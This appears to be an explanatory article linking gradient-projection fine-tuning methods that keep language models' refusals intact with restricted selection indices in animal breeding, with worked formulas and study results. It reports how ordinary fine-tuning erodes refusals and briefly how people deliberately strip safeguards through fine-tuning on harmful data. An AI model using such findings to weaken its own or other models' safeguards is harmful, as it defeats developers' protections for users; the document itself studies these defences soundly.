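# Fine-tuning that holds safety behaviours fixed, compared with restricted selection indices in breeding

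## Why does training a model on one task change its safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job such as answering medical questions or writing code. It often makes the model refuse fewer dangerous requests, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Researchers have developed methods that restrict the training so that the model improves at the new task while its refusals stay the same.

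Animal and plant breeders faced a similar problem much earlier. Choosing parents for one trait tends to change other traits too, sometimes in unwanted ways. Since 1959, breeders have been able to use a restricted selection index, which is a weighted score for choosing parents, built so that the expected genetic change in certain traits is zero.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers arranged in tables called weight matrices. The model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Each layer multiplies its incoming activations $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and passes on the result, $Wx$, after some further processing. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, this product changes by $\Delta W x$. Because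 $x$ depends on the prompt, the same $\Delta W$ can have a large effect for one prompt and almost none for another.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a prompt paired with a desired response, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response, so a low loss means that the model finds the desired response likely. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Taken together, the entries form the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step the other way, over and over:

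$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g_{\text{task}}$ for the task gradient and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative that needs less computing power, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$ to get $W + BA$. If $W$ is square with 4,096 rows, it has almost 17 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. One of the two usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from the unchanged model.

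### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only on general text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse with further training. They may show the model harmful prompts paired with refusals and lower its loss on those refusals, or they may collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and train the model towards the preferred ones. Refusal is then a safety behaviour, meaning a measurable way of acting that the developers want to keep. The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer.

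Safety training can take surprisingly few examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on a further 256 safety examples. The models already refused most harmful prompts, and the training cut their attack success rates on the paper's benchmark from 6.2% and 7.3% to zero.

Part of a model's safety behaviour shows up in a small number of tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safety-trained model with its counterpart without safety training and identified the 50 tokens whose probability differed most on harmful prompts. "I", "cannot" and "assistant" were among the top ten. Raising the scores of these tokens in the model without safety training cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens left it at 35%. Blocking the 50 tokens altogether had a much weaker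 effect, raising the rate to 41.5%. These tokens therefore strongly influence refusal, though the model evidently has other ways to refuse.

None of this gives refusals a compartment of their own. The weights that produce "I cannot" also produce the answers to arithmetic problems, and a step that lowers the task loss moves them with no regard for what else they do. For a small update $\Delta$, the change in any loss is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the update (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). A task step is $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{task}}$, so the safety loss changes by

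$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety gradient. Take an imaginary model with two weights, a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (1, 4). The inner product is 3 − 4 = −1. With a step size of 0.1 the task loss falls by about 1 and the safety loss rises by about 0.1. Had the inner product been positive, the same step would have made the model safer, and had it been zero the safety loss would have stayed put. The approximation holds only for small steps; over a whole training run the curvature of the loss matters too, and Guo and colleagues put most of the blame there.

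### The evidence that harmless training weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every response for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly did somewhat less damage. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

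Qi and colleagues distinguished this accidental weakening from deliberate removal of safeguards, in which someone trains a model on harmful answers, or on innocent-looking examples written to make it obey every instruction. Deliberate removal weakens the safeguards much more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers then got the worst grade on more than 90% of the test prompts. The subject here is accidental weakening, where the developer wants to keep the refusals and will accept a restriction on the training. Such a restriction wouldn't stop someone who has the weights and wants the refusals gone, because they would leave it out. Research on the two problems overlaps, because many protective methods are meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and researchers often test them on data with harmful examples mixed in.

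The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the effect has not gone away. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples from Alpaca and measured the attack success rate, in per cent:

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
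| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

At their settings, 100 examples amount to 25 training steps. Training this rough may have damaged the model in general, which could explain part of the change in safety behaviour but cannot explain all of it. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28%, barely above guessing, after 5,000. But Qwen lost fewer than five points after 100 examples and still went from refusing nearly all harmful prompts to answering most of them. The extra refusal training did not help either. The Llama model that had been trained on 256 safety examples started from a rate of zero and ended at 85.7%.

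It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will reduce a given model's refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 combinations of model and data, and compared refusal rates averaged over seven benchmarks. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Training on mathematics problems lowered it by between 0 and 5.6 percentage points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another.

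Some of this spread comes from how safety is measured. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council report that harmless fine-tuning sometimes improves measured safety. Qwen-3-4B gave harmful responses to 27% of their test prompts before training on school mathematics and to 8.5% afterwards. They also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter did the same with harmful requests, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The direction of a change can also depend on the test. After the same mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. That may be why the literature disagrees about this case. Seth and colleagues measured a drop of 2.8 points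 in the model's refusals, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes the loss of safety as substantial, though smaller than the loss from harmful data.

The studies show that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals and occasionally destroys them, and that a single benchmark is poor evidence of whether this has happened. These results come almost entirely from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile.

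### The aim as a constrained problem

What the developer wants can be put as an optimisation problem: make the task loss as small as possible, on condition that the safety behaviour changes by no more than a set amount. With $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\Delta$ for the total update, a common version is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0+\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0+\Delta) - L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

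The safety loss here is the average loss on a set of prompts paired with safe responses, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use this constraint as their baseline and point out that an average can hide large increases on a few prompts. If the loss stays the same on 95 prompts out of 100 and rises by 2 on each of the other five, the average rises by only 0.1. The constraint may well still hold even though the model has started answering five harmful requests. They prefer to limit the share of prompts whose loss rises by more than a threshold.

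Another version puts the condition on what the model produces. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, require that

$$\lVert f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every harmful prompt } x$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output. This is stricter in two ways. It covers each prompt separately, and it forbids change in both directions, so an update that made the refusals firmer could break it as well. It also freezes whatever faults the original model had, since the standard is the old output and not a good one.

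In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) look for the largest task gain possible within a fixed limit on drift. They define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the divergence is $D$, the average increase in the probability of bad outputs on the reference prompts cannot exceed $\sqrt{D/2}$. A drift of 0.02, for example, allows an increase of at most ten percentage points. That is a lot for a behaviour that is supposed to stay fixed, so a useful guarantee needs a very small limit on drift.

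Developers can also drop the hard limit and minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on safety and somewhat reduces task performance. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this kind of penalty as a way to solve the constrained problem.

### The breeder's version

Suppose a turkey breeder wants birds that are heavier when young, because that is when they go to market, but no heavier as adults, because the breeding stock has to be fed all year. If the breeder simply keeps the heaviest young birds as parents, their offspring will probably be heavier at both ages.

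The reason starts with the breeding value. An animal's weight reflects its genes and its circumstances, such as feed, disease and luck. Its breeding value is the part that it can pass on, the summed average effects of its genes, expressed as a deviation from the population mean. As Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, explains, the offspring of selected parents deviate from the old mean by the average breeding value of those parents. Heritability, written $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to variation in breeding values. It links what the breeder does to what the breeder gets:

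$$R = h^2 S$$

In the breeder's equation, $S$ is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population mean on average, and $R$ is the resulting change in the mean of the next generation. Dividing $S$ by the standard deviation of the trait gives the selection intensity $i$. Keeping the top 5% of animals gives an intensity of about 2.06.

The genetic correlation $r_A$ is the correlation between breeding values for two traits. It arises mainly because many genes affect both. It can also arise because variants of different genes happen to be inherited together, and that part fades over the generations. If the genetic correlation is not zero, selecting on trait $X$ moves trait $Y$, a change that breeders call the correlated response:

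$$CR_Y = i\, h_X h_Y\, r_A\, \sigma_Y$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ as measured. Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Let both weights have a heritability of 0.4 and let the genetic correlation between them be 0.7, with standard deviations of 0.5 kg for young birds and 1.5 kg for adults. One generation of selection on young weight at an intensity of 1 adds 0.2 kg to the young birds. It adds 0.42 kg to the adults, which nobody selected on at all.

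This happens in real populations. Walsh describes an experiment in which breeders selected fruit flies for more or fewer abdominal bristles over 25 generations. The high and low lines ended with averages of 33.4 and 2.4. They also differed in the number of bristles on another part of the body, with averages of 26.4 and 12.8, although breeders had not selected these flies for that trait. Combined with results from a second pair of lines selected on those other bristles, this gave an estimated genetic correlation of 0.37 between the two counts.

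It is the inherited correlation that counts here. Imagine that heavy young turkeys become heavy adults only because some pens get better feed. The chosen parents would then be large at both ages, but their offspring would show no correlated response in adult weight. Breeders therefore keep two tables. The phenotypic covariance matrix $P$ holds the variances and covariances of the traits as measured, and the genetic covariance matrix $G$ holds those of the breeding values. For several traits at once the breeder's equation becomes

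$$R = G P^{-1} S$$

with $R$ and $S$ now lists containing one entry per trait. Strictly, the equation predicts a single generation, since selection itself alters the genetic variances, though in practice it usually serves for several.

The turkey breeder's aim can now be written in the same form as the developer's. The breeder chooses parents to make the entry of $R$ for young weight as large as possible while keeping the entry for adult weight at zero. Leaving adult weight out of the selection will not achieve this, because the off-diagonal entry of $G$ means that selecting for young weight also changes adult weight. The breeder has to measure adult weight too and select against the part of it that comes with growth in the young birds.

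## How does a restricted selection index hold a trait still?

The turkey breeder must use each bird's two weights to decide whether to breed from it. A selection index multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the breeder ranks the birds on the total. H. Fairfield Smith devised the ordinary index in 1936 for comparing plant varieties, and Hazel applied it to animals in 1943, according to *Selection Index Estimation from Partial Multivariate Normal Data* (Smith and Pfaffenberger, 1970). The restricted index, which Kempthorne and Nordskog derived in 1959, is the ordinary index with a correction subtracted.

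### The ordinary index

Let $P_j$ be an animal's measured value for trait $j$, as a deviation from the population mean. (With one subscript $P$ is a measurement; with none it is still the phenotypic covariance matrix.) The index is

$$I = b_1P_1 + b_2P_2 + \dots + b_nP_n$$

and the breeder has to find the coefficients $b$. Ideally the breeder would rank the animals on merit, the total value of what each can pass on:

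$$H = a_1A_1 + a_2A_2 + \dots + a_nA_n$$

Here $A_j$ is the breeding value for trait $j$, and $a_j$ is its economic weight, meaning what one extra unit of the trait is worth. Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so the index has to predict $H$ from the measurements, and the best coefficients are those with the smallest average squared error:

$$E\big[(H-I)^2\big] = a^{\top}Ga - 2b^{\top}Ga + b^{\top}Pb$$

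The first term is the variance of merit, which doesn't depend on $b$, and the last is the variance of the index. The middle term is twice the covariance between the two. It contains $G$ and not $P$ because the theory treats an animal's circumstances as unrelated to its breeding values, so a measurement is informative about merit only through its inherited part. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $Pb = Ga$, and therefore

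$$b = P^{-1}Ga$$

This is the Smith–Hazel index. The list $Ga$ holds the covariance of each measurement with merit. Multiplying by $P^{-1}$ gives less weight to noisy measurements and avoids counting the same information twice when two measurements overlap. With a single trait the formula reduces to $b = h^2a$, so a bird that is 1 kg above average at a heritability of 0.4 gets credit for 0.4 kg. With several traits, a measurement can have a nonzero coefficient even when its trait is worth nothing, because it helps to predict another trait that has value.

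The same coefficients also maximise the expected gain in merit, as Beavis and Lamkey (2021) explain in *Multiple Trait Selection*. Breeders can instead improve one trait for some generations and then turn to the next, or discard every animal that falls below a set standard in any trait. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, cite comparisons in which the index produced a larger response than either method, under conditions such as normally distributed traits.

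But a breeder must know many constants to build the index. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, listed the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between each pair of traits. That makes eight numbers for two traits and 120 for ten.

The breeder's equation gives the effect of the index on each trait. If the breeder keeps the top scorers at selection intensity $i$, the chosen parents exceed the population mean by $S = iPb/\sigma_I$, where $\sigma_I = \sqrt{b^{\top}Pb}$ is the standard deviation of the index. Putting this into $R = GP^{-1}S$ makes $P$ cancel:

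$$R = \frac{i\,Gb}{\sigma_I}$$

Each trait's expected change is therefore proportional to its own entry in the list $Gb$.

### Adding the restriction

To hold a trait still, the breeder has to make its entry in $Gb$ zero. Let $C$ be a matrix with one column for each restricted trait, holding a 1 in that trait's row and zeros elsewhere. The restriction is then

$$C^{\top}Gb = 0$$

The index must have no covariance with the breeding value of any restricted trait. In the turkey flock, birds with high and low index scores would then have the same average breeding value for adult weight.

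Among all the coefficients that satisfy this condition, the breeder wants those that predict merit best. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles such problems by adding the condition to the quantity to be minimised, multiplied by an unknown number for each restriction. With $v$ for the list of these multipliers, and without the variance of merit, which $b$ cannot affect, the breeder minimises

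$$b^{\top}Pb - 2b^{\top}Ga + 2v^{\top}C^{\top}Gb$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $Pb + GCv = Ga$, or

$$b = P^{-1}Ga - P^{-1}GCv$$

Multiplying both sides by $C^{\top}G$ turns the left side into $C^{\top}Gb$, which has to be zero. What remains is an equation for the multipliers, with the solution

$$v = (C^{\top}GP^{-1}GC)^{-1}\,C^{\top}GP^{-1}Ga$$

Substituting this back gives the restricted index:

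$$b = \left[\mathbf{I} - P^{-1}GC\,(C^{\top}GP^{-1}GC)^{-1}\,C^{\top}G\right]P^{-1}Ga$$

The bold $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list as it was.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $P^{-1}Ga$ is the ordinary index. Multiplying it by $C^{\top}G$ gives the change it would cause in the restricted traits, apart from the factor $i/\sigma_I$. The inverse in the middle converts this unwanted change into the size of the correction needed. With several restricted traits, it also accounts for how correcting one shifts the others. $P^{-1}GC$ gives the direction of the correction. Each of its columns is the Smith–Hazel index for a breeder whose only goal was to raise the corresponding restricted trait. The restricted index is therefore the ordinary index minus just enough of these single-trait indices to keep the restricted traits from changing.

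Of all the sets of coefficients that satisfy the restriction, this one gives scores closest to those of the ordinary index, in mean square over the population, because the average squared error equals a constant plus the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa therefore describe the restricted coefficients as a projection of the unrestricted ones. Applying the matrix in square brackets a second time changes nothing, because the first application has already removed everything the matrix can remove. Each restriction takes one dimension from the set of possible indices, so five traits and two restrictions leave a three-dimensional set. A restriction generally reduces improvement because the breeder has a smaller set of indices to choose from.

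The economic weight of a restricted trait does not affect the restricted index. Giving adult weight a higher value would add a multiple of $P^{-1}GC$ to the ordinary index, and the correction would remove all of it. This is convenient when nobody can put a sensible price on the trait.

The multipliers can also be read as changes to the economic weights. Rearranging the solution gives $b = P^{-1}G(a - Cv)$, an ordinary index whose economic weights are lower by $v$ for the restricted traits. If the restricted trait started with an economic weight of zero, then $-v$ is the weight that would have produced no change in it without any restriction, as Beavis and Lamkey point out. A breeder who knew that weight in advance could use it in an ordinary index and get the same ranking.

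### Two traits worked through

With one improved trait U and one restricted trait R, most of this machinery drops away. (As a subscript, R stands for the restricted trait and not for the response.) The condition $C^{\top}Gb = 0$ becomes

$$G_{UR}\,b_U + G_{RR}\,b_R = 0$$

where $G_{UR}$ is the genetic covariance of the two traits and $G_{RR}$ the genetic variance of R. This fixes the ratio of the coefficients. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't alter the ranking, so the breeder can set $b_U$ to 1 and get

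$$I = P_U - \frac{G_{UR}}{G_{RR}}\,P_R$$

The fraction is the average difference in U's breeding value for each extra unit of R's. For the invented turkeys with heritabilities of 0.4 and a genetic correlation of 0.7, the genetic variances are 0.1 for young weight and 0.9 for adult weight, and the covariance is 0.21, so the index is young weight minus 0.233 times adult weight. A bird that is 0.5 kg above average when young and 1.2 kg above average as an adult scores 0.22. A bird that is 0.3 kg above average when young and 0.3 kg below as an adult scores 0.37, so the breeder should prefer it.

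The phenotypic matrix $P$ doesn't appear in this index because two traits and one restriction leave only one possible ranking. $P$ still affects how much improvement that ranking produces. With three or more traits and a single restriction, the coefficients also depend on $P$.

A second invented example shows the whole calculation with rounder numbers. Both genetic variances are 1, both phenotypic variances are 2, and the genetic and phenotypic covariances are both 0.6. The breeder values only U, so $a = (1, 0)$ and $Ga = (1, 0.6)$. The ordinary index has coefficients of 0.451 for U and 0.165 for R. R has a positive coefficient even though the breeder does not value it, because animals with high R tend to carry good genes for U.

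By symmetry, the best index for R alone has coefficients 0.165 and 0.451. The multiplier is 0.792, and subtracting 0.792 times this index from the first index leaves coefficients of 0.320 and −0.192. The second coefficient is −0.6 times the first, which matches the short formula.

The table compares this index with three others. All figures are per unit of selection intensity, and the last column shows how far the chosen parents' own measurements of R lie from the population mean.

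| Ranking the animals on | Genetic change in U | Genetic change in R | Parents' measured R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Best unrestricted index, U + 0.37R | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| U − 0.3R | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Restricted index, U − 0.6R | 0.45 | 0 | −0.42 |

The best unrestricted index improves U only slightly more than selection on U alone does, but it changes R considerably more. The restricted index keeps R from changing but loses 39% of the improvement in U.

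Choosing parents whose measured R is exactly average, as a breeder might do by intuition, still raises R by 0.22 (third row). The genes that make these parents good at U also tend to raise R, and their measured R is average only because their environment lowered it. Their offspring inherit the genes but not the environment. To keep R at the old mean in the next generation, the breeder has to choose parents whose measured R is below average, here by 0.42. This shortfall is entirely environmental, since the parents' breeding values for R average zero.

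### What the calculation assumes

Deriving the coefficients requires only variances and covariances. To predict what happens when a breeder keeps the top scorers, the usual theory also assumes that measurements and breeding values follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, an index that has zero covariance with R's breeding value is independent of it, so the breeder can keep any fraction of the flock without shifting R. Without that assumption, selection can shift R even when the covariance is zero. For example, if birds with very high scores and birds with very low scores both carried genes for heavy adults, the covariance could still be zero, but keeping the top scorers would make the next generation heavier.

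Merit also has to be linear, so that an extra 100 g of young weight is worth the same in a small bird as in a large one. If it isn't, the breeder is maximising the wrong quantity, but the restriction still holds because it doesn't involve the economic weights. Those weights are rarely as constant as the theory requires. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa note that they can vary over time and between places.

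Their conditions for a valid index include that selection takes place at one stage of life, that generations do not overlap, and that the selected animals all have the same opportunity to leave offspring. The last condition matters for the restriction because if parents with genes for heavier adults happened to leave more chicks, adult weight would rise even with a perfect index. The theory also counts only the additive effects of genes, leaving out those that depend on particular combinations. This simplification seems reasonable, since including dominance between gene variants changed the response by less than 1.5% in one study that Cerón-Rojas and Crossa cite.

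The most demanding assumption is that the breeder knows $P$ and $G$. Smith and Pfaffenberger observed in 1970 that most researchers treated both matrices and the economic weights as known. In their simulations, they estimated only $P$, from 100 complete records and 75 partial ones, and used the true $G$. Even so, one coefficient with a true value of −2.49 had a typical error of about 1.7.

The restriction $C^{\top}Gb = 0$ contains $G$ but not $P$, so a poor estimate of $P$ reduces the improvement in U without changing R. An error in $G$ can change R. If the true genetic covariance in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.6, selecting on the index U − 0.6R would lower R by 0.07 per unit of selection intensity.

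$G$ is also the harder one to estimate, because breeders cannot measure breeding values and have to infer their covariances from relatives. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2021) state that the covariance between one trait in an animal and another trait in its half-sibling is a quarter of the genetic covariance. The breeder therefore multiplies the observed covariance by four, which also multiplies its sampling error by four.

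Even a correct $G$ may become inaccurate, because the theory treats the covariances as fixed, but they depend on how common each gene variant is, which selection changes. Mortimer and James (1987), in *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection*, modelled two traits affected by four genes and found that the restriction generally kept working only when a single gene affected the restricted trait. They concluded that restricting a trait over the long term may be very difficult unless breeders re-estimate the covariances. The formula also sets only the expected change over the next generation to zero, so random genetic drift can still move the actual mean of a small flock in either direction.

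### Restricted BLUP and genomic indices

The index described so far uses each animal's own measurements, taken under comparable conditions. Modern breeders usually have records on thousands of related animals from different herds and years. They combine these records using BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction), which estimates each animal's breeding values from its own records and those of its relatives, while adjusting for herd, year and similar effects. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa note that BLUP reduces to the selection index when no such adjustment is needed. They also cite a comparison in which index selection achieved 94.5% to 99.4% of the response from BLUP, with less inbreeding.

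Quaas and Henderson added the restriction to BLUP in 1976. Restricted BLUP looks for the predictions with the smallest squared error, on condition that they have zero covariance with the breeding values of the restricted traits. In *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint*, Satoh (2019) works out what the method would estimate if the records contained no error at all. Each animal's list of breeding values $A$ turns into a list of restricted breeding values:

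$$A_{\text{restricted}} = \left[\mathbf{I} - GC\,(C^{\top}GC)^{-1}C^{\top}\right]A$$

With two traits, the entry for R becomes zero and the entry for U becomes $A_U - (G_{UR}/G_{RR})A_R$. This is the two-trait index again, with true breeding values in place of measurements.

Satoh warns that running ordinary BLUP and then applying this matrix to the results would give a different outcome from restricted BLUP. Predictions vary less than the true breeding values, and they usually shrink more for a trait with poor records than for one with good records, so the ratio taken from $G$ is wrong for the predictions. Satoh also describes versions that impose the restriction on only some of the animals in a population.

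Genomic indices start from DNA. Breeders estimate the effects of many genetic markers in a population that has both DNA data and trait records, and then add up these effects to predict the breeding values of animals that have only DNA data. This would help the turkey breeder, who otherwise has to wait for the birds to grow up before knowing their adult weight. The index now weights predicted breeding values directly. If $\Gamma$ is their covariance matrix, it takes the place of both $P$ and $G$ in the restricted formula, which simplifies to

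$$b = \left[\mathbf{I} - C\,(C^{\top}\Gamma C)^{-1}C^{\top}\Gamma\right]a$$

For two traits, the breeder subtracts $\Gamma_{UR}/\Gamma_{RR}$ times the prediction for R from the prediction for U. The ratio now comes from the covariances of the predictions, so it accounts for their shrinkage. The restriction holds as long as the predictions covary with the true breeding values as $\Gamma$ implies, which they may not do if the marker effects are out of date or come from a different population.

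Breeders can also require a trait to change by a set amount instead of holding it still. *Selection index for beef cattle that maximizes overall growth* (2025) uses genomic predictions to increase total weight gain while controlling birth weight, since heavy calves cause difficult births. In one of the paper's examples, the index lowers birth weight by the required 2.5 kg and still increases final weight, even though the two traits have a positive genetic correlation.

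## How does projecting gradients protect a safety behaviour?

Gradient projection protects a safety behaviour by removing the part of each training step that would change the safety loss. A developer can calculate this part from the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss, whereas a breeder has to estimate from data on relatives how selection will change a restricted trait.

### From the inner product to the projection

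A small task step changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The inner product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when the angle is more than 90°. In that case the task step raises the safety loss, and researchers say that the gradients conflict.

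The developer can avoid this by subtracting some multiple $c$ of the safety gradient from the task gradient. The right multiple makes the new inner product zero:

$$g_{\text{safe}} \cdot (g_{\text{task}} - c\, g_{\text{safe}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}$$

The projected gradient is therefore

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

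In a model with two weights, the task gradient might be (1, 0) and the safety gradient (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 2, so $c$ is −0.5. Subtracting −0.5 times (−1, 1) from (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). With a step size of 0.1, the original step lowers the task loss by 0.1 and raises the safety loss by 0.1. The projected step lowers the task loss by 0.05 and leaves the safety loss unchanged. The projection halves the progress on the task because the two gradients are 135° apart. If they were nearly perpendicular, it would remove almost nothing.

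Stepping against the projected gradient lowers the task loss at least as fast as moving in any other direction that leaves the safety loss unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* by splitting the task gradient into a part along the protected direction and a part perpendicular to it, which is the projected gradient. Steps that leave the safety loss unchanged are perpendicular to the protected direction, so the first part has no effect on how much they lower the task loss. A step of a given length therefore lowers the task loss most when it points directly opposite the second part.

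Their proof also covers several protected directions. Subtracting the gradients one after another would not work in general, because they overlap and the second subtraction can bring back some of what the first removed. The developer first has to turn them into perpendicular directions of length one. If these are the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection is

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{task}} - UU^{\top}g_{\text{task}}$$

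These columns span the protected subspace. All of this holds for small, plain gradient steps and for the safety loss on the prompts that supplied the gradient. An optimiser such as AdamW can put back part of what the projection removed, because it rescales the step separately for each weight.

Gradient projection predates its use for safety. Farajtabar and colleagues proposed orthogonal gradient descent in 2019 for continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Their method stores gradient directions from earlier tasks and removes them from later updates. In 2020 Yu and colleagues introduced gradient surgery for models that learn several tasks at once, projecting each task's gradient wherever it conflicts with another's. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this to reinforcement learning,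 treating reward and safety gradients differently depending on whether the angle between them is below 90°.

### Blocking harm or blocking any change

The formula removes the task gradient's component along the safety gradient, even when that component would improve safety. Suppose the safety gradient in the example were (1, 1). The ordinary task step would then lower both losses by 0.1. Projection would turn the task gradient into (0.5, −0.5), which would halve the progress on the task and eliminate the improvement in safety.

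A two-sided rule forbids change in either direction, so it also blocks updates that would improve the safety behaviour. A one-sided rule projects only when the task and safety gradients conflict. It uses the direction $d$ closest to the task gradient for which $g_{\text{safe}} \cdot d \ge 0$, whereas the two-sided rule requires this inner product to equal zero. The restricted selection index is two-sided, since it sets the expected change in a trait to zero.

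A model can lower its loss on refusals by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. A one-sided rule does nothing to stop this, though it seems the obvious choice for a developer who only wants to avoid making the model less safe. A two-sided rule at least resists the increase in refusals.

### SafeGrad: project on conflict, then add a safety step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use the one-sided rule. They have in mind a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The company needs a small trusted set of harmful prompts, and the standard experiments use 100. At each training step, SafeGrad

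1. calculates the task gradient on a batch of the customer's data;
2. calculates the safety gradient on a batch from the trusted set;
3. projects the task gradient if the inner product is negative, and otherwise leaves it alone;
4. adds $\rho$ times the safety gradient, with $\rho$ normally 1, and updates the weights.

It therefore protects one direction at a time and recalculates that direction at every step.

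The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current model's, averaged over the trusted prompts. It compares the probabilities of every possible token, whereas an ordinary loss on written refusals uses only the tokens in those refusals. This difference matters most when there are few examples. With ten trusted prompts, 4.6% of the model's responses to harmful test prompts were unsafe, compared with 31.5% under the ordinary loss.

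With this loss, SafeGrad leaves the first step unrestricted, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting weights and its gradient there is also zero. SafeGrad has a direction to protect only once the model has begun to drift. The divergence also grows whichever way the probabilities move, so the one-sided rule resists firmer refusals as well as weaker ones.

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review snippets to classify as positive or negative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples were harmful prompts with harmful answers. They compared SafeGrad with ordinary fine-tuning and four other defences. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data, and Lisa alternates between task and safety training. BESA ties safe behaviour to a secret trigger that the company adds to every prompt. PTST leaves out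 the safety instructions during training and restores them when the model is used. The attack success rates below are the percentages of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

| Method | Attack success, 5% harmful data | Attack success, 25% harmful data | Average over five mixtures | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 | 94.3 |
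| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 | 94.2 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 94.1 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 22.5 | 15.2 | 93.6 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 93.7 |

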